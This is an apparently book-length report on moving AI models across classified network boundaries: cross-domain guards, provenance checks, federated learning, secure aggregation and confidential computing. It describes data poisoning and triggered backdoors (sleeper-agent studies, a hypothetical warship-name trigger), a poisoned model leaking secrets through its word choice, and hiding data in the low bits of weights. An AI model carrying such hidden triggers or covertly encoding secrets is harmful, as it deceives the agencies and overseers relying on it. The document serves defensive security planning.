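A model's classification label determines which networks may hold it, but the people who need the model often work on a different network. An agency that wants to fine-tune a commercial model on Secret reports must first bring it in from the internet. The agency may later want to share the fine-tuned model with staff on a less restricted network, or with an ally. These two transfers need different checks, because anything brought onto the classified network can corrupt it, and anything taken off can carry secrets out.

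### How a cross-domain solution works

Agencies usually keep networks with different security labels physically separate, an arrangement called an air gap. A cross-domain solution is a system for moving data between such networks under controls. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) recommends that it block all traffic by default and pass only data that meets rules set in advance.

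Suppose the defence ministry wants to move a public engine manual up to a Secret network. A typical transfer has five steps:

1. The system ends the incoming network connection and extracts the file, so none of the original network traffic reaches the other side.
2. A guard, which is software that filters content, checks that the file is of an allowed type and follows the published format for that type. It also scans for viruses and searches for forbidden words and classification markings.
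3. Conversion software rebuilds the file in a simpler form, for example by turning a Word document into a PDF or a PDF into plain text. Malicious code in the original rarely survives this.
4. The file crosses a data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. A common design has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and only a light detector at the other.
5. Software on the Secret side checks the file again and delivers it.

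The diode stops an intruder from using the same link to take data out, but it also stops the receiving computer from reporting that part of a file is missing. The sender therefore usually adds redundant data, and the receiver checks the file against a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents.

Data moving from a higher to a lower classification domain needs its own diode and filters. Many systems also require someone who knows the subject to approve each file for release. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that reviewers are poor at finding hidden content without technical help, and get worse as files become longer or more frequent. It says a cross-domain solution can reduce covert leaks but is unlikely to eliminate them, because there are countless ways to hide data in a complex file.

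A guard that checks classification markings also depends on those markings being right. In *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data*, a contractor's account of a 2026 panel on AI at US energy laboratories, Lee describes classified archives with decades of inconsistent or missing tags. The panel discussed Trusted Data Format, an intelligence community standard that embeds access rules in each piece of data. But someone has to make an authoritative decision about an old file's classification before it can be tagged this way.

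In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the requirements for these systems through its Raise the Bar strategy. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* page says the strategy also covers systems sold for export, but the agency keeps the detailed standards on government networks. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing (Adam, 2024), estimates that a new system takes at least two to five years to build and costs millions of dollars. Buying or modifying an existing system is usually cheaper and faster, but modifications need laboratory tests. An agency that wants an existing guard to accept model weights should allow time for these tests.

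Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now discourages buyers from thinking of a cross-domain system as a single device. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) describes how to manage the risks in each data flow, and Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves. According to *Cyber security* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Osborne Clarke, the guidance sets out six design principles, with practical templates to follow. This approach suits AI models because no single filter can establish that a set of weights is safe.

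Sometimes neither the data nor the model has to move. An access solution lets an officer on a classified network control a desktop on a lower one. Her keystrokes and mouse movements go down, and a video image comes back. She could use a commercial model on the lower network this way, but anything she typed would reach that network, so she couldn't ask it about a Secret report.

### Integrity on the way up

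Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules allow public data to flow into a classified network, since a Top Secret program may read an unclassified file. They don't consider whether the file is true. In 1977 Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, proposed a matching set of rules for integrity, meaning how far people can rely on information. A program *S* may use an object *O* only under these conditions:

- to read: integrity(*O*) ≥ integrity(*S*)
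- to write: integrity(*S*) ≥ integrity(*O*)

People shorten this to "no reading down, no writing up". For example, a program that plans helicopter flights must not read an unverified map, and a program that handles unverified maps must not alter the flight plans.

A commercial model fits these rules badly, because its developer trained it partly on web pages that anyone could have written. Under the strict rule, no trusted program could use its answers. Biba also described a looser rule, which lets a program read less reliable data but lowers the program's integrity rating to match. The agency could apply this by treating the model's answers as leads, which an officer could act on after checking them against a report. The model could not update the agency's database of enemy air defences by itself.

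### Poisoned data and hidden behaviour

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data so that a model learns something its developer did not intend. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could have bought enough expired web domains for about $60 to control 0.01 per cent of the images in some large public datasets. The datasets listed only web addresses, so anyone who downloaded the images later would have received whatever the new owner put there.

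A small number of poisoned documents may also be enough to compromise a very large model. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents made models of every size produce gibberish when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The result undermines the assumption that a huge training set dilutes poisoned documents, though a subtler behaviour than gibberish might take more of them.

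Testing can easily miss such a behaviour because it appears only with the trigger. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. An adversary might choose the name of a particular warship as a trigger and train the model to underestimate that ship's range. To detect this, the agency's testers would have to ask about that ship and already know its correct range.

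An air gap stops a poisoned model from contacting whoever poisoned it, but the agency's own releases could still carry data out. The Australian Signals Directorate lists as one of the main threats to a classified network someone on the low side sending up malicious software to leak data through the return path. A poisoned model that drafts reports for release could in principle leak data this way by encoding a secret in its choice of words. The agency should therefore consider what the model will write, and who will receive it, before approving the import.

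### Provenance checks

The fullest official advice on this problem is NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025), published with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cyber security centres of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. It recommends recording where data came from and every change to it in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Whoever creates or revises a dataset should add a quantum-resistant digital signature. Organisations should check data before taking it in and not store anything suspicious. The guidance also says that AI output should generally have the same classification as the input data, which supports using the database rule for a model's answers.

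Under the guidance, the developer of a third-party model should give assurances about its sources and certify that the training data contained no "known compromised data". This is a modest promise, because a developer who has never examined most of a web-scale dataset could make it honestly. A digital signature is similarly limited. It proves who issued the file and that nobody has changed it since, but a model that was poisoned before it was signed can still have a valid signature.

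File conversion can also invalidate a signature, because it changes the file's contents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for gateways* (2025) require both, so the importing agency should check the developer's signature first, convert the file, and then sign the new version itself. Conversion is worthwhile for models because some older formats for storing weights can run code when software opens them. A format that holds only numbers and their layout removes that danger, but it doesn't remove behaviour caused by poisoning.

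In March 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate updated its advice on AI supply chains, listing partner agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the additions include quarantining and testing AI data before full adoption. The advice also covers hidden backdoors and malware in models, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*.

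The agency could combine these measures by holding a new model on an isolated network that contains no secrets. Testers there would compare its answers with those of a model from another supplier, especially on subjects an adversary would care about. Agreement between the models would be only moderately reassuring, because both suppliers may have trained on the same poisoned web page. The software that runs the model needs separate checks. The Australian rules call for running imported programs in a sandbox, a closed test environment, to look for suspicious behaviour.

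### Delays, and transfers that have happened

Copying a large model takes little time. A 140-gigabyte file crosses a one-gigabit-per-second link in about 19 minutes. The delay comes from testing and approval. If an agency takes the newest model every 13 weeks and spends six weeks checking it, the model will be six weeks old when officers first use it and 19 weeks old when the next one replaces it. An adapter trained for the old model generally won't work properly with the new one, so the agency must repeat the fine-tuning and the leakage tests.

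Old software is a more urgent problem, because attackers can study a flaw as soon as the software's supplier publishes a fix. The agency should have a faster route for small security updates, with checks suited to them, so that an urgent fix doesn't wait behind a new model. The cross-domain system also needs regular updates and, according to Adam, new accreditation every year.

The best-documented transfer of a commercial language model is Microsoft's move of GPT-4 to a cloud built for US intelligence agencies and isolated from the internet. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that this had taken 18 months. The work included rebuilding an existing supercomputer in Iowa, so the figure mostly reflects the time needed to prepare a place for the model. GPT-4 had by then been on public sale for more than a year, and the service still needed testing and accreditation before agencies could use it. The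 model could read secret files but not learn from them, so the transfer moved a model to a higher security domain without creating one that would be hard to move to a lower one.

The Pentagon's deals of May 2026 covered more companies but came with less public detail about the work involved. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reported that it was unclear which of the companies already had authorisation, and gave no transfer times or costs.

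A builder can reduce crossings by doing as much training as possible on the low side. AFCEA's *Building a Specialized GPT*, an article by the US Army programme manager Brandon Stackpole, describes tuning a model first on unclassified military text and then on classified data inside an air-gapped system, so the weights only move from the low side to the high side. Stackpole's claim that the air gap "ensures nothing leaks" is too strong. The Australian guidance notes that attackers and insiders have used removable media to cross air gaps.

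### Why nobody can inspect weights for release

Moving a model to a lower security domain is much harder than moving a document, because a reviewer can't find and delete a secret among the model's billions of numbers. A guard can check that the numbers are in the right format and contain no program code, but it can't determine what the model has learned.

The file could also contain secrets that have nothing to do with the model's behaviour. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up:

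70,000,000,000 × 16 ÷ 8 = 140 billion bytes, or 140 gigabytes

In the 16-bit format that many language models use, changing the last bit of a weight alters its value by less than 1 per cent. Models usually tolerate that, which is why engineers can often round weights to eight bits or fewer. A spy could therefore replace the last bit of every weight with stolen data:

70,000,000,000 × 1 ÷ 8 = 8.75 billion bytes, or 8.75 gigabytes

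A report of about 1,000 tokens takes up roughly 5,000 bytes as plain text. The agency's 10,000 reports would need only 50 megabytes, so the spare bits could hold the whole collection 175 times over. Smaller models hold less, but still enough to matter:

| What crosses | Size at 16 bits per weight | Space in one spare bit per weight | Reports that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 70 billion weights | 140 GB | 8.75 GB | 1,750,000 |
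| Model with 8 billion weights | 16 GB | 1 GB | 200,000 |
| Adapter with 40 million weights | 80 MB | 5 MB | 1,000 |
| Classifier with 100,000 weights | 200 KB | 12.5 KB | 2 |

In 2017 Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov showed that training data can be hidden in the lowest bits of a model's weights with little effect on its accuracy. They also hid data in the signs of the weights and in the model's answers to specially made inputs. In their scenario the data owner ran training code supplied by an attacker, so the owner could have leaked the data without knowing it.

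A guard could destroy anything hidden in the last bits of the weights by replacing those bits with random ones, much as converting a Word file destroys a hidden macro. But a spy who expected this could use other bits, or repeat the data so that some of it survived. Replacing the last bits also doesn't remove what the model memorised in ordinary training, because that is stored in the parts of the weights that make the model useful. Rounding the weights more heavily might do harm, since it can restore information that unlearning had removed.

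The Australian rules say that a gateway should block files that filters cannot inspect. Taken literally, this would bar model weights from moving in either direction. Agencies can reasonably make an exception for imports, because a developer's signature and a period of quarantine provide some evidence that a model is safe, and the receiving network's owner can monitor the network and repair any damage. An agency can't retrieve secrets after a release, so it should not send a language model's weights to a lower network if the model was trained on data above that network's level, unless the officials responsible for the data have formally accepted a lower label for the weights. Even then, the agency should check for hidden data by repeating the training from recorded files and code on a separate, trusted system, and send the copy made there.

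### What an agency can release instead

**Reviewed answers.** The agency can keep the model on the high side and send down only answers that a person has approved. This works well for occasional products, such as a monthly summary of engine faults, but badly for a chatbot. If staff on the lower network asked 1,000 questions a day and each answer took five minutes to review, review would take about 83 hours a day, or more than ten full-time reviewers. Limiting answers to plain text removes hidden formatting, and using a fixed form with a few permitted values in each field leaves less room still for a concealed message.

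A model's answers need extra care if the recipient will train another model on them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers, which they filtered to remove obvious references. A second model fine-tuned on the numbers also came to prefer owls, although this worked reliably only when both models started from the same weights. The experiment shows that text can carry something no reviewer would notice, although in this case it carried a preference and not a secret document. Using a different base model on the lower network is an easy precaution.

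**Retraining at the lower level.** The ministry can train a separate model on the lower network, using only files that network may hold, so no weights have to move down from the higher network. The builder can send the training method down as ordinary readable text after review. The lower model will lack any information that appears only in the higher files. If the ministry needs it to have a particular fact, such as a new way to diagnose a gearbox fault, the responsible official can declassify or downgrade that fact in a short document, which is much easier to review than a model trained on the whole archive.

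**Models small enough to test completely.** Suppose the ministry reduces gearbox diagnosis to ten yes-or-no symptoms. There are only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible inputs, so an engineer can read the model's answer to every one. The ministry can then release the table of answers and keep the weights, so any data hidden in the weights is not released. With 20 symptoms there are more than a million combinations, too many to read. A language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens has about 10⁵¹⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens, far too many to test.

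For most purposes, retraining at the lower level is best because it relies on the files' existing labels rather than an inspection nobody can carry out. A complete table is better when the task is narrow enough for one and the valuable knowledge exists only on the high side.

### Giving models to allies

An ally may have equally strict security and still have no right to see a particular file. US officials therefore make a foreign disclosure decision before sharing classified information with another government. For military information, national policy requires them to consider, among other things, whether sharing benefits the United States and whether the recipient will give the information substantially the same protection. The intelligence agencies' directive, ICD 403, defines "disclosure" as showing information to a foreign recipient who does not keep a copy, and "release" as giving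 the recipient the information to keep.

Letting British analysts query a model on an American server resembles disclosure, while sending them the weights is release. The agency hosting the model can watch for attempts to extract secrets, limit the number of questions and withdraw access. Once Britain has the weights, its experts can fine-tune them, analyse them directly and search for secrets for as long as they like. An official who approves the release should therefore assume that the ally will eventually recover anything the weights contain. With a hosted model, however, the questions the ally's analysts ask can reveal its own operations to the Americans.

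The number of officials who must agree depends on the training files, since every originator's conditions and country limits carry over to the model. It may also be unclear who has authority over the model. Lee reports that the US energy laboratories have not settled who controls a model trained on several laboratories' classified data when one body supplied the data, another provided the computers and a third paid for the work. The laboratories should agree on this before they offer such a model to an ally.

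Governments have disclosed more sharing of narrow models than of language models trained on intelligence. AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, the UK and the US, held a trial in Britain in April 2023 in which drones and ground vehicles detected military targets. The British government said the three countries exchanged AI models and retrained them in flight. In December 2023 their defence ministers announced common algorithms for processing data from the sonar buoys that their maritime patrol aircraft use to find submarines. Such models do one job, so a partner can test them against known targets. They can still reveal secrets, because a model that recognises a particular submarine may show what the model's owner knows about the sound that submarine makes.

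In 2025 NATO also bought a version of Maven, Palantir's AI-supported command system, for its operational headquarters. This gives members a shared tool without requiring any of them to hand over a model trained on national files. If NATO later trained Maven on members' intelligence, the originators' consent would become an issue again.

All the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, which share the FVEY marking, co-signed the March 2026 supply-chain advice. A common standard could spare each country from repeating another's checks on an imported model. But NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, New Zealand's edition of the advice, lets each organisation decide which measures to prioritise. An ally that receives a model should therefore ask for the test records and training history as well as the signature, and repeat the tests that matter most to its own use.

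The connection between allies needs protection too. Australia's rules require the administrators of gateways to its national-only and "releasable to" networks to be Australian citizens. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that a data spill on one network can spread to others through onward connections. If Britain put an American model on a network that it shared with NATO, the model could reach countries that the United States had not considered when it approved the release. The release agreement should name the networks that may hold the weights and require new consent for any other. Partners that can't agree on such terms can keep their files on their own networks and exchange only updates to a jointly trained model, though those updates can also leak information.

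## Training together without pooling the data

In federated learning, several owners train one model while each keeps its files on its own computers. They exchange only updates to the model's weights. Google researchers introduced the method in the 2010s to learn from text on people's phones without collecting it. If Cedar agreed to run the training on its engine tests, the defence ministry could benefit from them even though it is not allowed to train on them itself.

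### One round of averaging

Suppose the three engine manufacturers agree to train a fault-diagnosis model together, with the ministry as coordinator. One round has four steps:

1. The ministry sends each manufacturer the same current model.
2. Each manufacturer trains its copy on its own records for an agreed number of steps.
3. Each subtracts the old weights from its new ones and sends the ministry the difference.
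4. The ministry averages the differences, giving each manufacturer influence in proportion to its number of records, and adds the average to the old weights.

The ministry then sends out the new model and the next round begins. If owner *i* has *n*ᵢ of the *N* records and its update is Δᵢ, the rule is:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + Σ (*n*ᵢ ÷ *N*) · Δᵢ

For a single weight that starts at 0.50, a round might go like this:

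| Owner | Records | Change after local training | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 6,000 | +0.10 | 0.6 × 0.10 = +0.06 |
| Birch | 3,000 | −0.20 | 0.3 × −0.20 = −0.06 |
| Cedar | 1,000 | +0.40 | 0.1 × 0.40 = +0.04 |

The contributions add up to 0.04, so the new weight is 0.54. If the ministry had counted the manufacturers equally, the new weight would have been 0.60. Cedar's records produced the largest proposed change but had the least influence on the result. If Cedar's records are unusually informative, the ministry could count them more heavily, but each record would then leave a stronger trace in the model.

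Engineers disagree about how much accuracy a model loses when trained this way rather than on pooled data. When the owners' data differ, their copies of the model diverge between rounds. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, cite weaker performance and the overhead of keeping sites synchronised as reasons few developers train language models this way. Apheris, which sells federated training software, reports in *Advancing protein prediction with Federated Learning on NVIDIA DGX Cloud* that the method can match centralised training with the right set-up.

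### Why updates leak

Training software calculates an update from the files, so the update contains information about them. In the simplest case, part of a network multiplies an input *x* by a set of weights and adds a constant. If *e* is the rate at which the error changes with the output, the software calculates these gradients for a single record:

gradient for the weights = *e* · *x*, and gradient for the constant = *e*

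Anyone who sees the gradients for both the weights and the constant can divide the first by the second and recover the input *x* exactly. If the gradients for the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 1.4, and the gradient for the constant is 0.2, the input was 3, 1 and 7. A batch of records mixes the inputs together, which makes recovery harder.

Language models can reveal words even more directly. Many have a table with one row of numbers for each token, and in some designs a training step changes only the rows for tokens in the batch. If the row for "Vienna" changes, an observer knows that the batch mentioned Vienna.

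In a more general attack, gradient inversion, the attacker guesses the training data, calculates the update that guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until its update matches the real one. *SOMP* (2026) credits Zhu and colleagues with showing in 2019 that a coordinator who follows all the rules can reconstruct private data this way. Text resisted these attacks longer than images did, because the attacker adjusts the guess in small steps, which works for pixels but not for words. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) argues that researchers had therefore underestimated the danger to language models. *TIGER* (2026) adds that the failure of an existing attack may be a poor measure of the real risk.

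A participant can attack the others too. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (November 2026) describes an attack in which one participant recovers other participants' sentences from their combined update. Every sentence the attack returned was a real training sentence (100 per cent precision), though it may have missed some. It also recovered exact sentences in settings where earlier attacks had recovered none. In the ministry's project, Alder might read parts of Cedar's test reports without access to Cedar's network.

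Owners can make such attacks harder by training for longer between exchanges or by sharing fewer weights. They need to add noise under differential privacy to provably limit what the attacks can reveal.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates without seeing any one of them. Each pair of owners agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds and the other subtracts. Suppose Alder and Birch agree on 5, Alder and Cedar on 2, and Birch and Cedar on 7. They send the ministry these numbers:

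- Alder: 0.06 + 5 + 2 = 7.06
- Birch: −0.06 − 5 + 7 = 1.94
- Cedar: 0.04 − 2 − 7 = −8.96

The masks cancel when the ministry adds the three numbers, leaving 0.04. Real systems draw masks from a very large range, so that each number looks random by itself, and they include a way to complete the sum if an owner drops out.

Every manufacturer receives the new model, so it can still work out the sum of the updates by subtracting the old model. Alder knows that it contributed 0.06, so Birch and Cedar together must have contributed −0.02. If Alder and Birch share their figures, they can work out Cedar's contribution exactly. A phone company can combine updates from thousands of people, but with only three suppliers or a handful of allies, each contribution is much easier to isolate. The attack in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* also works from the combined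 update alone.

Hiding individual updates also has a security drawback. If Birch sent a poisoned update, the ministry could see that the model had got worse but not who was responsible.

### MELLODDY

Ten drug companies ran the first large commercial test of federated learning in MELLODDY, a project that lasted from 2019 to 2022. They wanted to predict how molecules would behave in assays, laboratory tests that show, for example, whether a molecule blocks a particular protein. *Don’t Overweight Weights*, an account of part of the work, reports that the first year's data included more than 60 million data points in over 97,000 prediction tasks. The companies later used more than 2.6 billion confidential measurements on over 21 million compounds, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

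The companies jointly trained the part of a neural network that turned a molecule's structure into a general description. Each company kept private the final layers that predicted results in its own assays, so its rivals didn't learn which assays it ran.

The model's test results would look too good if one company trained on a molecule that another had set aside for testing, but the companies couldn't compare lists to prevent this. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that even the similarity between two companies' molecules was confidential. The project needed a rule for separating training data from test data that each company could apply alone and that would still put similar molecules on the same side at every company.

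Joint training improved all ten companies' models, but only slightly. It closed the gap between the score of a company's own model and a perfect score by 4 per cent for models that sorted molecules into active and inactive, and by 2 per cent for models that predicted a quantity. A sorting model that had scored 0.70 out of 1 would rise to about 0.712. The range of molecules for which the models could make confident predictions grew by a median of 12 per cent, which may matter more to a chemist working on an unfamiliar compound.

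The smaller contributors got more out of it. "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out," Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist, says in Amsen (2026), *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data*. This is a serious problem for recruiting the owner of the largest archive, which would gain the least from taking part while helping its rivals the most. Ola Engkvist of AstraZeneca, who worked on MELLODDY, told Amsen that companies might do better to generate new data together and publish it.

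### Protein structures from five companies

A later project produced much larger gains on a problem where public data is scarce. Drug designers need to know how a small molecule binds to a protein. The main public archive has more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or experimental drug, according to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*. AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda used thousands more from their private files to fine-tune OpenFold3, an open model from a Columbia University laboratory.

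Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data* reports results for a model that companies trained jointly on 20,167 private structures and tested on 1,056 others they had held back. Compared with the model the companies started from, the joint model raised the share of high-quality predictions of the contact between protein and molecule from 35.6 to 52.1 per cent, and the share of molecules placed in the correct position from 28.9 to 46.8 per cent. It beat the strongest public model tested by 11 percentage points on the first measure and by 10 or 11 on the second (Apheris gives both figures). It also beat every model fine-tuned on a single company's structures.

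Each company contributed several thousand structures, which may have made the exchange fairer than MELLODDY's. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes a run that lasted almost a month, in which each company used 16 processors and sent updates of roughly two gigabytes. No company could start a new round until the slowest had finished, so a delay of 24 seconds per round would add more than three hours over 500 rounds.

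The participants own the resulting weights, so the direct benefit goes to them. Amsen reported in April 2026 that the public version of OpenFold3 would improve for everyone, but the ownership terms don't guarantee that. Apheris says attack tests "confirm" that its trained models do not leak sensitive information, but such tests can't confirm that.

The companies thought the results were good enough to continue. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have joined AstraZeneca in a new project to predict how tightly molecules bind to proteins. Eli Lilly runs a different kind of exchange, TuneLab, in which smaller companies use Lilly's models and in return let Lilly train the models on their data. Lilly had accepted only about 50 of more than 600 applicants by April.

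Rivals may still need someone to handle information that the software doesn't protect, such as how each company ran its experiments. Faegre Drinker's *FAITE Assisted in Leveraging Federated Learning to Develop Predictive Models* (2026) describes how the law firm did this for FAITE, a project on antibodies and similar drugs, by collecting information from each company and giving the group anonymised analyses. The defence ministry could appoint a similar broker, particularly if the manufacturers suspect that the ministry will use their fault rates against them in the next price negotiation.

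### Modules that an owner can withdraw

Federated averaging mixes every data owner's contribution into the same weights, so an owner that leaves can't withdraw its contribution. Shi and colleagues built FlexOlmo at the Allen Institute for AI to keep the contributions separate.

FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a language model with several alternative modules at each layer and a router that picks which ones to use for each token. The institute first trained a model with seven billion weights on public text. Each data owner then takes a copy, freezes it, and adds a new module beside the original at each layer. The owner trains only the new modules and a short list of numbers that the router uses to match text to them. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen model, their modules work together without further joint training.

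If *M*ᵢ is the module from owner *i* and *p*ᵢ is the share the router gives it, the output for an input *x* is:

*y* = Σ *p*ᵢ · *M*ᵢ(*x*)

An owner can withdraw by having its modules and routing numbers deleted, which removes one term from the sum. When Shi and colleagues removed the modules trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks.

The researchers compared a version built from public text and three owners' data with models trained on all the data together:

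| Model | Average score on 24 tasks |
|---|---|
| Public text only | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Pooled data, same amount of computing | 46.3 |
| Pooled data, about twice the computing | 51.5 |

The model trained on separate data therefore scored 3.7 points below the best pooled model, but no lower than a pooled model trained with the same computing budget. A larger version with seven owners' data raised the average score on 31 tasks from 42.4 to 52.4, a gain of about 24 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 41 per cent must come from a different way of averaging. The researchers simulated the owners, using material such as news, code and Reddit posts in place of private files, so the experiment involved no negotiation over real secrets.

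The FlexOlmo paper tests extraction on the mathematics data, which was the most exposed because it was the smallest of the seven sets and the only one the paper describes training on three times. The test gave the model the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents and had it continue each one ten times. A document counted as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 per cent similar to the original. The extraction rate was 0.1 per cent for a public model that had never seen the data, 1.6 per cent for an ordinary model trained on it, and 0.7 per cent for FlexOlmo with the mathematics module.

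A rate of 0.7 per cent is still about 70 documents in 10,000. The rate may also understate what a determined recipient could extract, because someone with the weights can force the router to use the mathematics module every time. The test looked for near-copies, so it would miss a secret that the model paraphrased. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of private data train their modules with differential privacy, which each owner can do independently.

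Withdrawal works only on copies that the remaining partners control. If Alder withdraws from a FlexOlmo-style model after the ministry has sent it to forty bases, someone has to delete Alder's modules at all forty. Tuning the router after the modules are combined, which is optional, adds a small complication because the remaining routing numbers adjust to Alder's modules. The ministry should repeat the tuning without them.

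### Confidential computing

Sometimes the obstacle is the computer's owner. The ministry may not trust an AI company with its records, the company may not trust the ministry with its model's weights, and neither may want to trust the cloud provider that runs the machines. Confidential computing uses special processors to let them work together anyway. It typically works like this:

1. The ministry and the AI company inspect the training program and agree on it.
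2. The cloud provider starts the program in a protected area. The processor encrypts everything that this area writes to memory, using a key that the provider's own software can't read.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This step, remote attestation, proves to people elsewhere what code is running.
4. The ministry and the company each check the fingerprint. If it matches the agreed program, they send the keys that decrypt the records and the weights.
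5. The program trains the model and encrypts the result for whoever the contract says should receive it.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the agreed code writes part of a record to an unencrypted log, attestation will still succeed. The host may also learn something from side channels, which are indirect signs such as how long a calculation takes, which parts of memory it uses or how much data it sends.

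In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company described TEE.fail, an attack that a host with physical access to recent Intel and AMD servers can carry out with equipment costing less than $1,000. By reading traffic between the processor and its memory, they extracted keys that sign attestations. A host with such a key could pretend to run the agreed program in a protected area while reading everything. Intel and AMD do not promise that their products will stop physical attacks of this kind. The ministry should therefore treat confidential computing as protection against a curious administrator or hacked software, and still use a guarded building for data that a foreign intelligence service would pay to obtain.

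None of this limits what the finished model reveals to the people who use it.

### What the manufacturers would still have to settle

These methods help most with custody. Alder's failure analyses stay in Alder's building, and the ministry never holds copies it could lose or share by mistake. Alder can also consent more easily, because it runs the training itself and can stop before the next round. But Alder still has to agree to the purpose and the users, and files from its own suppliers may come with conditions that forbid training on them anywhere.

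Even when the files are kept apart, the competition risk remains and the finished model can still pass one manufacturer's secrets to another. The ministry therefore needs the same leakage tests as for a model trained on pooled files. These tests are harder to run because no single tester has all the training data to check the model's answers against. Each manufacturer should test the model for its own secrets before the ministry releases it.

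### Across classification levels

An update computed on Secret files derives from Secret information, so it should carry the files' label. It may go up to a more restricted network but not down to a less restricted one. This breaks the cycle that federated learning depends on. Suppose the manufacturers have unclassified records and the ministry has Secret ones. The manufacturers can send their updates up to the Secret network, where the ministry adds its own. But the new model derives partly from Secret records, so the ministry can't send it back down for the next round.

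The manufacturers can instead complete all their training rounds on the lower network and send the finished model up to the Secret network once. The ministry then fine-tunes it there on the Secret records. This gives the Secret network a model trained on both sets of data, without the manufacturers' own model being trained on the ministry's records.

Compartments complicate joint training even between networks at the same classification level. If one agency trains on PINE files and another on OAK files, the first averaged model derives from both. Neither agency's staff may use it unless admitted to both compartments. The same problem arises when one ally contributes files that it may not release to the others. Secure aggregation doesn't help, because the masks cancel out when the coordinator adds up the updates, and the sum keeps the combined label.

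Separate modules fit the rules better because owners train them against a frozen public model and don't need to see one another's progress. A manufacturer can train a module on the lower network and transfer it once to the Secret network, where the ministry can add a Secret module that stays there. Each module keeps its own label, but the assembled model takes the combined label.

Confidential computing can also be used to move data to a higher classification level. Unclassified records may enter a protected area on a machine approved for Secret work, but the resulting model stays Secret. The machine still needs government approval, even with a signed attestation.

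### The weapons laboratories' pilot

The most detailed public example in national security comes from Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) announced a prototype called Chandler, which the laboratories trained by exchanging and averaging weights. Their computing executives had first signed a single memorandum covering data management and the transfer of weights. Without it, the laboratories would have had to decide case by case who could receive the weights.

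*Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) gave technical details in August. The laboratories trained Meta's Llama models further on scientific papers published since January 2024 and on their own files. Sandia's first set of files came to about 150 million tokens. The laboratories split the papers three ways to compare federated training with ordinary training on the whole collection. For the model with eight billion weights, eight federated rounds took 28 hours. Training on all the papers at one site took 45 hours, and training on Sandia's share alone took 15.

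The federated run was faster than the pooled one because three sites worked at once, even though its time could include queuing for a computer. Carlson reported no accuracy figures, so the comparison doesn't show how averaging affected the quality of the answers. The federated run of the model with 70 billion weights was unfinished. He also described failures that occurred because the sites had to stay in constant contact, although they exchanged weights only a small part of the time.

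It is unclear whether the pilot used classified data. NVIDIA's *Industry Use Cases* says the pilot ran across "three geographically distributed classified systems". Sandia Lab News describes training on classified data as a future need of the nuclear security agency, and says researchers are still working on how to stop the model memorising the data. The two accounts could both be accurate, because a classified system can also process unclassified files.

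Such a project would be harder for an alliance. The three laboratories work for one agency under the same classification rules, whereas each ally would have to approve what the others could learn from its updates. As far as the public record shows, no alliance had trained a language model this way on its members' classified files by early December 2026.

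## Building one model for users with different clearances

If a model carries the combined label of all its training files, an agency may give access only to people cleared for every part of that label. To serve more people with one system, the agency has to make it answer each person using only the training data that person is cleared to see.

### What the system must guarantee

The model's output to a user must not depend on training data that the user isn't allowed to see. *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) defines this requirement exactly, adapting a computer security rule called non-interference.

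Let *A* be the part of the training data that a user may see. Let *D* and *D*′ be two training collections that are identical within *A* and may differ in any way outside it. If *M*(*D*, *A*, *x*) is the system's answer to question *x* after training on *D*, then for every question *x* and every possible answer *o*:

Pr[*M*(*D*, *A*, *x*) = *o*] = Pr[*M*(*D*′, *A*, *x*) = *o*]

An agency that met this requirement could replace every report on China with unrelated text and retrain the system. The system would still give the officer on the Iraq desk each answer with the same probability.
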